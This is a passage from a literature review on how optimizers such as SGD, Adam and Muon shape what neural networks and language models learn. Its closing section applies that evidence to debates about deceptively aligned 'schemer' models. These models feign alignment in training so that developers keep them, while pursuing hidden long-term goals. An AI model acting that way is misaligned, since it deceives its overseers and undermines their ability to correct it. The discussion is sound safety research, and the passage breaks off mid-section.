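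The construction proves that adaptive methods can generalize much worse, but not that they usually do. *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* (Choi et al., 2019) attributes much of the gap on real tasks to incomplete tuning. With a very large stability constant ε, Adam turns into SGD with momentum, so Adam should do at least as well as SGD when all its settings are tuned. The paper's experimental results were consistent with this. *Disentangling Adaptive Gradient Methods from Learning Rates* (Agarwal et al., 2020) combines the step length of one optimizer with the step direction of another, and concludes that differences in the effective learning rate confound many comparisons.

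These replies weaken the claim that adaptive methods are worse in practice, but they are less informative about implicit bias. If the best ε is large, the tuned Adam is close to SGD, so its equal accuracy is no evidence that Adam at its usual settings has the same bias as SGD.

### Training without noise, and from a bad start

Geiping and colleagues (2022), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with the full dataset at every step and matched the accuracy of SGD. They adjusted the training procedure and added explicit regularization, including a penalty on large gradients similar to the one that finite steps impose implicitly. Mini-batch noise is therefore not necessary for good accuracy on this task. However, the experiment doesn't show that the architecture is responsible for that accuracy, because it still used gradient descent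 and replaced part of an implicit bias with an explicit one.

At the opposite extreme, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, first trained networks on random labels and then continued with the correct ones. Without explicit regularization, SGD fitted the correct labels but generalized badly. With regularization, the initial training on random labels did not hurt final generalization. By contrast, in Peleg and Hein's experiment, SGD started from random weights that already fitted the data and improved almost every network. Evidently, SGD can improve on typical solutions but cannot escape every bad one, so its usual success depends partly on where it starts.

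### Similar errors, different forecasts

In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) tested whether equally accurate networks make different forecasts of how much stock prices will fluctuate the next day. They trained four architectures (a fully connected network, a convolutional network, an LSTM and a transformer) with each of SGD, Adam and Muon, using 13 random seeds per combination. The inputs were the previous 100 days of volatility for S&P 500 companies, and the test set contained 564,795 observations.

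Average test errors ranged from 0.575 to 0.591, on a scale where always predicting the mean would score about 1. Only 7 of the 66 pairs of combinations differed significantly after correction for multiple tests. A simple linear model with hand-chosen averages did slightly better than every network, at 0.567. Many different functions can therefore have similar errors on this task, probably more than in image recognition.

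The team measured the distance between two networks' functions as the root-mean-square difference between their predictions on the test set. They compared the distance between networks trained with different optimizers to the distance between repeated runs of one optimizer. In a second experiment, they gave all the optimizers, including Adam and Muon, the same three sets of initial weights and the same order of training data.

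| Architecture | Adam to Muon, 13 seeds | Repeated runs, 13 seeds | Adam to Muon, paired starts | Repeated runs, fixed data order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.054 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.007 |
| Convolutional | 0.058 | 0.048 | 0.079 | 0.044 |
| LSTM | 0.069 | 0.052 | 0.082 | 0.062 |
| Transformer | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

The columns for repeated runs give the larger of the two optimizers' values. In 11 of the 12 optimizer comparisons in the paired experiment, changing the optimizer moved the predictions 1.3 to 7.8 times as far as changing the initial weights did. The exception was the transformer's Adam–Muon comparison. For the fully connected network, SGD and Adam had almost identical errors, but their predictions differed by 0.059, about 9% of the typical forecast error.

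The largest ratio, 7.8, is high mainly because the distance between repeated runs of the fully connected network fell from 0.040 in the first experiment to 0.007 in the second, probably because the data order no longer varied. The distance between Adam and Muon hardly changed. The ratio therefore rules out the initial weights as the explanation for the difference between the optimizers, but the data order may matter almost as much as the optimizer. When both the initial weights and the data order varied, across 13 seeds, only 4 of the 12 comparisons showed a difference clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs.

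Cortesi and colleagues also took a fully connected network trained with SGD and continued training it for 20 epochs, with and without a tenfold cut in the learning rate. The cut roughly tripled the curvature of the loss, from 29 to 85, and moved the predictions by 0.055 relative to the unchanged run, nearly as far as replacing SGD with Adam had. The optimizer is therefore only one of several training choices that can change the function by a similar amount.

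These differences can affect how much a portfolio trades. The team used the forecasts to sort stocks into portfolios. On held-out data, the high-volatility portfolio replaced 16.5% of its holdings per day when the forecasts came from the fully connected network trained with SGD, and 10.7% when they came from the one trained with Muon. The two portfolios had almost identical risk-adjusted returns before trading costs.

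### Simple and rich features

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) identifies a more specific difference: SGD relies on simple features, while Adam uses a wider range. Its theoretical example has one cluster of negative points on the left and two clusters of positive points on the right, one high and one low. A vertical line separates most of the points, but the best boundary bends around the negative cluster and uses both coordinates.

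In a two-layer ReLU network, gradient descent with infinitely small steps provably turns every neuron to point left or right, which gives a straight decision boundary. Under sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, the neurons for the positive class point diagonally up or down, which gives a bent boundary. The two methods differ because the vertical part of the gradient is weaker than the horizontal part, but sign descent moves the weights equally far in both directions. The proof assumes unlimited data, a fixed output layer and a linear loss. In an experiment with 5,000 examples and a standard loss, the boundaries had shapes similar to those in the proof, but Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher than gradient descent's.

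The gap was much larger when a simple feature predicted the training labels but was misleading in the test.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch, color reversed in the test | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above a vehicle, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Same networks, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Same networks, output layer retrained | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean rule with a simpler misleading cue | 89.6% | 97.9% |

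In the vehicle task, the label depends on whether the lower half of the image shows a car or a truck, while the digit in the upper half agrees with the label 95% of the time. The network trained with SGD scored 0.8% on its worst group, the combination of digit and vehicle on which it did worst. Retraining only the output layer raised that score to 71.0%, so most of the information about vehicles was already in the hidden features, and the original output layer had relied on the digit instead. Adam's score was still almost 14 points higher after retraining, so the optimizers had also produced different hidden features.

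This advantage and Wilson and colleagues' counterexample have much the same cause. Equalizing the steps gives more influence to features with weak gradients, which helps when those features are informative and hurts otherwise. Vasudeva and colleagues don't claim Adam is better in general, and they note that a preference for simple features can improve accuracy when the test data resemble the training data.

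An optimizer's advantage can also disappear after a small change to the task or the network. In Zhang and Liu (2026), *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, networks with one hidden layer had to learn three rules, the rarest of which applied to 10% of examples. On that rule, Muon reached 67.6% accuracy, against 55.6% for SGD with momentum and 56.0% for Adam. Muon led only when the networks were free to fit irrelevant background inputs. When Zhang and Liu froze the first-layer weights attached to those inputs, accuracy rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam.

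### Neural collapse

Optimizers can also give networks different internal structures without changing their accuracy much. Neural collapse is a symmetrical arrangement that often appears in a classifier's last layer late in training. The features of all images in a class cluster around one point, the points for different classes spread out at equal distances and angles, and each class's output weights line up with its point.

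In *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) planned 3,888 training runs across two convolutional architectures, three image datasets and six optimizers with many settings. They found that collapse depended on how adaptive optimizers apply weight decay. Adam with coupled weight decay adds the decay term to the gradient and then rescales the sum. AdamW, the decoupled version, rescales only the gradient and shrinks the weights separately. Networks trained with Adam often collapsed, while those trained with AdamW did not.

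The sum of the output weights over all classes explains part of the difference, since this sum must go to zero for full collapse. With cross-entropy loss, the gradients for the different classes always add up to zero, so the loss gradient in SGD leaves the sum unchanged while weight decay shrinks it exponentially. Sign descent uses only the signs of the gradients, which can change the sum. For example, gradients of −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for three classes add up to zero, but their signs add up to 1. In a simplified model with fixed features, Zhao and colleagues proved that sign descent with decoupled decay drives the sum away from zero. With coupled decay, the decay term can eventually reverse some of the signs, and the sum returns to zero if the learning rate decays suitably.

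Zhao and colleagues tested the explanation by mixing coupled and decoupled weight decay in different proportions while holding the total at 0.0005. As the coupled share increased, the networks moved steadily closer to collapse, while validation accuracy hardly changed. This comparison is cleaner than swapping unrelated optimizers because only one part of the update rule varies. It shows a difference in internal geometry, but they did not measure how often the networks disagreed on individual images.

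### What a fair comparison needs

Optimizers need separate tuning because the same setting can affect them differently. The learning rate that Cortesi and colleagues selected for SGD on the fully connected network was about 260 times Adam's, so a shared value would have made one of them perform badly. Comparing optimizers at a single setting can also exaggerate the difference between them. In one of Zhao and colleagues' setups, SGD with decoupled decay scored 0.80 on a measure of the mismatch between output weights and class features, far worse than ordinary SGD's 0.35. In each optimizer's best run, the scores were 0.10 and 0.13, respectively. AdamW's best run scored 0.49, so it remained far worse than both even in the wider search.

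A comparison of optimizers should account for training loss, because one optimizer may have reduced it further than the other. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes networks that learned to reproduce an image. With the same architecture, Adam and Muon reached different final losses, and the networks with lower loss had better internal representations. The difference could come from a bias toward better-organized solutions or from faster progress in training. Comparing the networks at equal loss helps separate these explanations, as Vasudeva and colleagues did for the Boolean task. But this can hide part of an optimizer's advantage, as in the dispute over guess and check, so it is best to report the results at the end of training as well.

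Cortesi and colleagues matched neither training loss nor weight decay across optimizers, so their results compare complete training recipes, not update rules alone. In the paired experiment, the fully connected network's final training error was 0.439 with SGD and 0.450 with Muon, and the selected weight decay was 0.0018 for SGD and 0.91 for Muon. Using the same decay coefficient would not have solved the problem, because its effect depends on the optimizer. With a coefficient of 0.0005, AdamW pulls a weight of size 1 towards zero by 0.0005 times the learning rate at each step. In Adam, the pull is roughly the same if the weight's typical gradient is 1, but 100 times stronger if it is 0.01. Researchers can avoid this problem by switching weight decay off or, as Zhao and colleagues did, by deliberately varying its form.

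Single runs are also unreliable. The convolutional network's average forecasting error was 0.016 higher with SGD than with Adam, but SGD's error had a standard deviation of 0.015 across seeds. Even with 13 seeds, the difference was not significant after correction.

### Whether architecture or optimizer explains more

Cortesi and colleagues varied both architecture and optimizer, so we can estimate how much each contributes to the variation between their 12 average test errors. By a standard calculation, the optimizer accounts for 46% of that variation, the architecture for 21%, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 33%.

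That ranking depends almost entirely on two combinations, SGD with the convolutional network and SGD with the LSTM, which had the highest and most variable errors. Without SGD, the architecture accounts for 60% of the variation and the optimizer for 38%. Both calculations concern very small differences in test error, and the same calculation on the predictions themselves could give a different result.

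*Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks* (2026) also compares the effects of optimizer and architecture, in networks that alternate between tasks. Its measure of plasticity varied from 0.456 to 0.565 across five training methods and from 0.568 to 0.626 across three network sizes. The optimizer had the larger effect, but the networks differed only in width and depth. Changing from a fully connected to a convolutional design could matter much more, as it does on CIFAR-10.

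Sometimes neither the choice of optimizer nor extra tuning makes any difference. On the hardest part of another task in Zhang and Liu's study, 20 optimizer configurations all scored between 49.9% and 50.5%, about chance. Freezing the weights attached to irrelevant inputs raised accuracy to about 70% for SGD, Adam and Muon. This restricted training but left the inputs and layers unchanged.

No general ranking follows from these results, since a set of similar optimizers will make the architecture look more important.

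### Designing optimizers for their solutions

Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to judge optimizers by their solutions as well as their speed, because the architecture determines only which functions a network can represent, and training may not reach all of them. Their example is recurrent networks, which can in theory carry out any computation. If the gradient vanishes over long sequences, training may never find many of those computations.

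In their first example, Pascanu and colleagues tested forgetting by training small networks on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. They compared SGD, AdamW and Shampoo, tuning each separately and giving all three the same starting weights in each of ten trials. Most optimizers treat each weight separately, while Shampoo also takes account of how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others. The networks trained with Shampoo retained more of the earlier tasks, and their features had a lower effective rank. In a second test, networks learned pairs of digits one after another. Those trained with Adam did well only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on the earlier ones.

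Their other example is a method for producing sparse networks that replaces each weight with a power of a new parameter. As in the w = u² model, small weights then move slowly and tend to stay near zero, so engineers can remove them with little loss of accuracy. Pascanu and colleagues would build this effect into the optimizer instead, by multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of that weight's size. Training would be slower and harder to tune, but they consider this acceptable if the solution is sparse.

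They also discuss two objections. The first is that a change of parameterization can often have the same effect as a change of optimizer, so it might be simpler to fix one and design the other. They reply that some biases are easier to build into the optimizer. The second is that engineers should let networks learn from data instead of choosing biases by hand. They reply that every optimizer already has biases, so it is better to understand and choose them.

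Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to new methods, and they used small networks. Designing an optimizer for a property such as sparsity or low rank also requires knowing that the property will help, and Vasudeva and colleagues' results suggest that the best bias depends on how future data will differ from the training data. A bias that helps on one task may not help on another. Muon led on Zhang and Liu's rare rule, but when the label was the product of ten hidden signs, it reached 75.0% accuracy, against 84.8% for SGD with momentum. When engineers can state the property they want, an explicit penalty may be easier to check than a new optimizer, although Pascanu and colleagues doubt that an ordinary penalty could reproduce the sparsity effect exactly.

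Their case is strongest for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, because the architecture is already fixed but engineers can still choose the optimizer.

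## Evidence from large language models

In pretraining, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Further training then adapts it to particular tasks. Nobody can sample the posterior of such a model or find its weights by guessing from scratch, so the evidence comes from narrower comparisons. Some researchers pretrain one architecture with several optimizers, and others start from pretrained weights and compare ways of adapting them.

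Most sentences can continue in several ways, so no language model predicts its pretraining text perfectly. Researchers therefore compare how well models fit by their validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. An optimizer that reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps may simply be faster, so differences that remain at equal loss are again better evidence that the optimizer changes what the model learns.

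### Muon, Adam and rare facts

In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 160 million weights on web text. After 10,000 steps, the validation loss was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. The corresponding perplexities (the exponential of the loss) were 35 and 51, equivalent to choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

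The team then used Muon for only some of the weight matrices. In a transformer's attention layers, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens matter, and the value and output matrices determine what information to pass on. Using Muon for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 94% of the full improvement. Earlier research suggests that these matrices store most of a model's facts. Using Muon for the query and key matrices alone gave 9%, although they have as many weights as the value and output matrices.

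A small example shows why Muon might help with rare facts. Suppose a matrix stores two facts, each as a link between a subject vector and an answer vector, and one fact appears 100 times as often as the other. If the vectors for the two facts are perpendicular, the gradient has singular values in the ratio 100 to 1. Muon makes them equal, so both facts get the same step. The effect of sign descent, which Adam resembles, depends on the coordinates. If both vectors are (1, 1)/√2 for the common fact and (1, −1)/√2 for the rare one, the update before taking signs is proportional to

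(0.505, 0.495; 0.495, 0.505)

All four entries are positive, so sign descent moves them equally, which strengthens the common fact but not the rare one. If each fact had its own entry, sign descent would treat the two facts equally too. Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-layer model, in which Muon learns common and rare facts at a balanced rate whatever the vectors are, while Adam can learn them very unevenly.

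They also tested both optimizers on a knowledge task with common and rare classes. Both did well on the common classes, and Muon did better on the rare ones. This could still be a difference in speed, because models tend to learn rare facts late in training. In the example, sign descent would start to learn the rare fact once the gradient for the common one had shrunk enough. The two rules could therefore end up learning the same facts, even if stopping training earlier would leave their models with different ones.

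### How optimizers use extra width

In *Same Architecture, Different Capacity*, Jha and Reagen (2026) compared the internal features of models trained with different optimizers. They varied the feed-forward width D from 768 to 6,144 neurons in a transformer that has about 160 million weights at its standard width, and trained each model on 3.15 billion tokens.

They measured how many directions the neurons' activity used. If λᵢ is the variance of the activity along its i-th principal direction, their stricter measure of effective rank is

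R = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

If 100 directions have equal variance, R is 100. If one direction has as much variance as the other 99 together, R falls to about 4. The relation fitted across the eight widths was R ∝ D^β, so β = 1 means that the effective rank grows in proportion to the width.

For rare tokens, which make up over 97% of the vocabulary but a third of the text, effective rank grew in proportion to width raised to the power β, where β was 0.44 with AdamW and 1.02 with Muon. Doubling the width therefore raised the effective rank by about 36% with AdamW and doubled it with Muon. In models with about 350 million weights, β was 0.39 with AdamW and 1.13 with Muon.

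To test whether AdamW was only slower, they trained it for twice as long. They compared AdamW with a low-rank version of Dion, an optimizer related to Muon that restricts each update to fewer directions.

| Optimizer and steps | Perplexity, narrowest and widest model | β, all tokens | β, rare tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 6,000 | 38.15, 32.43 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| AdamW, 12,000 | 34.25, 28.29 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
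| Low-rank Dion, 6,000 | 34.18, 29.23 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Muon, 6,000 | 31.79, 26.15 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

The longer AdamW runs had about the same perplexity as Dion but a very different exponent. This is evidence that models with similar losses can have different features. However, the AdamW models had seen twice as many tokens. On rare tokens, the two optimizers had similar exponents after 6,000 steps and differed only when AdamW trained for longer. Muon has no matched comparison, because AdamW had not reached Muon's perplexity even after twice as many steps.

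The learning rates are another concern, because Muon and Dion adjusted theirs to the shape of each weight matrix but AdamW did not. AdamW's perplexity after 6,000 steps also rose from 31.68 to 32.43 between the third-widest and the widest model, which suggests that its learning rate did not suit every width. When Jha and Reagen tried three learning rates for each optimizer, AdamW's highest reliable exponent for rare tokens was 0.44 and Muon's lowest was 0.80. But they used each rate at every width, so the sweep does not rule out that tuning the rate for each width would change the exponents.

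Jha and Reagen also compared the optimizer's effect with that of an architectural change. In the larger models, replacing AdamW with Muon raised the rare-token exponent by 0.74. In the smaller ones, the effect of halving the number of attention heads while keeping the number of weights fixed depended on the optimizer. The exponent rose by 0.31 with AdamW and 0.37 with Muon, but hardly changed with the other three optimizers. A larger architectural change, such as replacing attention, might have had a larger effect. Each result comes from a single random seed, and Jha and Reagen acknowledge that effective rank does not fully describe how a model performs on tasks.

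### Equal loss, different performance

Differences in features can matter later, because adapting a model to a new task builds on them. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, using artificial languages for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They trained transformers with 235 million weights to fill in hidden tokens in sentences from a random grammar. They trained one model normally with AdamW and another with an added objective designed to make its features less useful for later tasks. They then froze both models and trained a simple classifier on their features to identify parts of each sentence's grammatical structure.

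| Source of features | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| The correct token probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The last row describes an imaginary model whose features are the correct answers to the pretraining task. It has the lowest possible loss but the least useful features. Two models can therefore compute nearly the same function during pretraining but different functions after adaptation.

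Liu and colleagues suggested that training favors flat solutions and that these have better features. Because the next token is uncertain, mini-batch noise continues even at the lowest possible loss. They proved that under certain conditions this noise makes SGD drift towards solutions with lower total curvature. On two of the languages, downstream accuracy rose by a further 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points after the loss had levelled off, while curvature fell. On a third task from the same grammar, the model trained with the harmful objective had more than twice the curvature of the normal one and was 5.5 points less accurate.

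The proof covers SGD with very small steps, but the models were trained with AdamW. The results with the harmful objective, like those with the poisoned image classifiers described earlier, show that worse solutions exist at the same loss. The experiments did not compare two standard optimizers, so they do not show that switching from AdamW to another one would lead to those solutions.

Newer results on ordinary text are mixed. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models that differ only in the strength of weight decay during pretraining. Models with lower pretraining loss usually reasoned better after fine-tuning, but in three of the five groups, some did worse than models with higher loss. Weight decay can therefore affect how well a model adapts in ways that pretraining loss does not predict.

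*Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared optimizers directly and found no such effect. Its two 130-million-weight models used the Mamba architecture, an alternative to the transformer. One was trained with AdamW alone and the other partly with Muon, and their validation losses differed by 0.017. Their average accuracies on seven tasks were 41.7% and 42.0%, with most differences within the noise. But models of this size perform near chance on several of these tasks, so the test could easily miss a real difference.

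Muon's advantage in loss is not universal either. In *OptiSelect* (2026), a data-selection study of models with 124 million weights, AdamW and a related optimizer, AdEMAMix, ranked ahead of a version of Muon on downstream loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found that a single curve predicted downstream performance from validation loss across several model sizes and ways of stretching limited data. That result makes large differences between models with similar losses less likely, but it concerns data and model size, not the choice of optimizer. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, warns that prompt format and benchmark noise can also produce apparent differences between such models.

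The evidence that models trained with different optimizers learn different features at equal loss is therefore stronger than the evidence that swapping AdamW for Muon changes what a language model can do.

### Random search around pretrained weights

In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) brought back guess and check for the second stage of training. Their method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a pretrained model and adds a small random number to every weight in each copy. It scores the copies on 200 training examples, keeps the best 50 and combines their answers to each new question by vote. It uses no gradients, and no guess depends on another.

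They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation ε raises a model's score s by at least m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

In the Qwen2.5 family, the density of perturbations that matched or beat the original model rose with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, none of 500 perturbations did so for the model with 0.5 billion weights, compared with 64% for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target, the share rose from 8% to 60%. Part of this increase could reflect greater resistance to noise, since a perturbation that leaves the score unchanged also counts. But the density of perturbations that improved accuracy by at least five percentage points also rose with size. Most of the good perturbations helped on one task and hurt on others.

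Gan and Isola tested RandOpt on six Qwen, OLMo and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights, using seven tasks that covered mathematics, programming, story ordering and chemistry. With equal training compute for all methods, they compared RandOpt with evolution strategies and with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that use gradients to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Evolution strategies also score randomly perturbed copies, but do so in many rounds. After each round, they move the weights towards the perturbations that scored well:

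θ ← θ + (α/nσ) Σ Fᵢεᵢ

Here Fᵢ is the score of the copy with perturbation σεᵢ, n is the number of copies, σ is the size of the noise and α is the step size. With 30 copies in each of 167 rounds, the method tests about as many copies as RandOpt. The sum estimates the gradient of the average score near θ, so evolution strategies may share some of gradient descent's bias even though they don't calculate gradients directly.

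| Model and task | Start | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt | Evolution strategies with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, GSM8K | 39.9% | 43.2% | 48.4% | 42.6% | 54.1% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.1% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8% | 69.0% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 85.0% | 75.6% |
| OLMo-3 7B base, programming | 29.1% | 57.9% | 58.5% | 61.8% | 40.5% | 56.8% |
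| Llama-3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8% | 9.9% | 10.0% | 60.3% | 63.6% | 62.5% |

Of the 42 combinations of model and task, RandOpt scored higher than both PPO and GRPO in 30 and higher than evolution strategies in 27. However, RandOpt used 50 votes per question, while the other methods used one. When evolution strategies also used 50 votes, they beat RandOpt in 26 combinations and tied in one. Voting also raised PPO and GRPO to about 79% on Countdown with the OLMo Instruct model, which removed much of RandOpt's lead. The best single perturbation still clearly improved on the original model but scored much lower than the vote.

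The reinforcement-learning baselines may also have been weak. In a separate test on GSM8K with the 3B Qwen model, a single large GRPO step at ten times the usual learning rate reached 83.5%, compared with 83.2% for the full GRPO run in the table.

Part of the improvement came from better formatting rather than better reasoning. On GSM8K with the same Qwen model, Gan and Isola found that 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and another 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. GRPO's gains also came partly from formatting.

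The follow-up post *Iterative RandOpt* (Gan and Isola, 2026) removes the need for voting at inference. After each round of guessing, it trains one model to imitate the reasoning of the best copies, then searches again around that model. Four rounds brought OLMo-3 7B Instruct to 92.9% on GSM8K, while evolution strategies stayed just below 89% with the same compute. But the imitation step uses gradients, so this result is weaker evidence of what random search can do alone.

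### Why the starting point matters

RandOpt's search begins at weights that gradient descent found, so its results do not show that a transformer's architecture is enough to produce these abilities. Its prior is concentrated around one trained network rather than being the distribution of untrained networks. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to untrained models, accuracy stayed near zero at every model size. RandOpt also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 with 0.1 billion weights.

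A smaller experiment shows that the pretraining data also shape this cloud. Gan and Isola trained a simple network to continue curves and then perturbed its weights. After training on many types of curve, the perturbed networks continued a line in many different ways, and some did better than the original network. After training only on lines, the original network was already nearly perfect. In an untrained network, small perturbations had almost no effect.

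Choosing 50 out of 5,000 random perturbations can convey at most about 400 bits of information about the task, far too little to teach a model arithmetic or programming from scratch. Nearly everything the adapted model can do must therefore come from pretraining, with the search selecting and combining abilities that already exist near the pretrained weights.

The choice of search method can still make a large difference. On Countdown, PPO and GRPO left the Llama model at about 10%, while evolution strategies brought it to 60%. On programming, RandOpt did much worse than the other methods with the OLMo base model. But on GSM8K, all four methods scored between 87.0% and 89.5% with the OLMo Instruct model. In cases like this, the pretrained weights matter more than the search method.

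Gan and Isola do not explain why pretraining surrounds a model with good solutions. An experiment could test whether the optimizer contributes by pretraining the same architecture on the same data, once with AdamW and once with Muon, and comparing the solution density around models with equal loss.

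## Use of the evidence in arguments about deceptive AI systems

Some AI safety researchers care about inductive bias because two models could behave identically in training for very different reasons. One might pursue the goal its developers intended. The other might have an unrelated long-term goal and behave well only so that its developers will keep it, which would let it pursue that goal later. Researchers call the second model a schemer or a deceptively aligned model. The training data cannot favor either model, so predicting which one training will produce depends on inductive bias.

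*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the problem with an example from the safety researcher Ajeya Cotra. A network learns to separate blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, then sees the same forms with the colors swapped. Sorting by color and sorting by form both fit the training data, but according to Hubinger, networks always sort by color. Such preferences can depend on the optimizer, since Vasudeva and colleagues found that a misleading color cue hurt networks trained with SGD more than those trained with Adam.

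### Path dependence

Hubinger considers two cases for how training might select a model. If path dependence is high, similar training runs can end with very different models, depending on what each model learns early. If it is low, similar runs converge on essentially the same model, the one the inductive bias favors most. He treats these cases as the ends of a range and leans slightly towards low path dependence.

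He cites *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* as evidence for high path dependence. In that paper, copies of an early language model fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalized very differently. For low path dependence, he cites grokking and Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with the posterior.

This evidence does not show where the bias comes from, because path dependence is different from optimizer bias. In the two-weight model, gradient descent from tiny initial weights reliably finds a solution that the architecture's prior does not single out. Guess and check follows no path, but it can return a different function on each run if the posterior is spread over many functions. The BERT copies could therefore differ even if SGD were sampling from the posterior.

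Grokking is also weak evidence for convergence. All networks with perfect accuracy on modular addition compute the same function on the possible inputs, but they can still respond differently to further training. In *The Grokked Illusion*, two equally accurate transformers forgot different amounts when they learned something new.

### The route to a deceptive model

Hubinger's argument for the high-path-dependence case assumes that training is varied enough to require a full understanding of what the developers want. Early on, the model learns rough substitutes for the intended goal. For example, agents trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin was always at the right edge of the level, learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Hubinger compares three routes from there:

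- **Internal alignment.** Training refines the substitutes until they match the intended goal. This would have to happen before the model learns much about its own training, although each refinement brings a smaller improvement.
- **Corrigible alignment.** Training replaces the substitutes with a pointer to the model's knowledge of what its developers want. The pointer can be slightly wrong in many ways, such as pointing to what one person says, and each error lowers performance until training corrects it.
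- **Deceptive alignment.** Training turns a substitute into a long-term goal. The model then infers that it should do what its developers want for now, so it puts everything it knows about their wishes to use. After that, improving its performance no longer requires changing the goal.

Gradient descent follows the steepest improvement, and Hubinger thinks that making a model deceptive offers the largest gain for the smallest change. This is the strongest version of the argument from path dependence, because it gives a reason why gradient descent would be more likely to produce a deceptive model. But nobody has measured how large a change is needed to produce a deceptive model or the alternatives. Gradient descent also moves in small steps, so giving slightly more weight to the distant future would have to improve the model's performance before the full deceptive strategy had developed.

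The CoinRun result gives some reason to doubt that correcting a goal is slow. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2023) largely fixed the agents' goal misgeneralization by moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes. However, these agents could not reason about their own training, so the experiment does not test what happens when a model can.

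### Counting possible schemers

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses arguments that do not depend on a particular route to scheming. In his "strict" counting argument, a model that is not a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Since this makes more schemers possible, we should expect SGD to select one, other things equal. The "hazy" version is only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something rules it out. Carlsmith finds the hazy version more convincing, although he calls it "not especially principled". In a related simplicity argument, training can give a schemer a very simple goal because almost any goal will do.

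*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Its example is a network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 solved problems. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so only about one in 10^(185 million) of the functions that fit the 992 problems gets more than half of the others right. Trained networks nevertheless generalize on this task, so SGD cannot be choosing uniformly among the functions that fit.

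They trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favor one. Under this rule, the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The probability is 1/3 if the chord's endpoints are random, 1/2 if its distance from the center is random, and 1/4 if its midpoint is random within the circle.

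### Counting weight settings instead

In the discussion that followed Belrose and Pope's essay, Hubinger objected that the overfitting example counts functions, while the counting arguments he favors concern weight settings. Many weight settings implement a simple function such as a straight line, and he argued that a fair count has to include all of them.

The evidence about random networks supports this reply. In Valle Pérez and colleagues' small network, some simple functions appeared far more often than they would if every function were equally likely. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, networks found by guess and check classified new images much better than chance. Counting weight settings therefore does not predict the severe overfitting that counting functions predicts.

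Belrose accepts the closely related idea that the distribution of initial weights induces a prior over functions, and that this prior gives a meaningful notion of simplicity. The remaining disagreement is whether such a prior favors schemers.

The choice of distribution still matters when we count weight settings. In the comments on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a critic proposed counting every possible setting of a huge transformer's weights at a fixed numerical precision, and expected only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent models among them to be friendly. But about half of all standard floating-point numbers are larger than 1 in magnitude, and common initializations for large networks almost never produce weights that large. The post's author accepted the proposal as a more reasonable starting point but replied that selection can outweigh the count. The author's example was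 that evolution produced legs, even though few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs. The author also disagreed with Belrose and Pope's claim that counting provides no evidence.

### Whether a schemer is simpler

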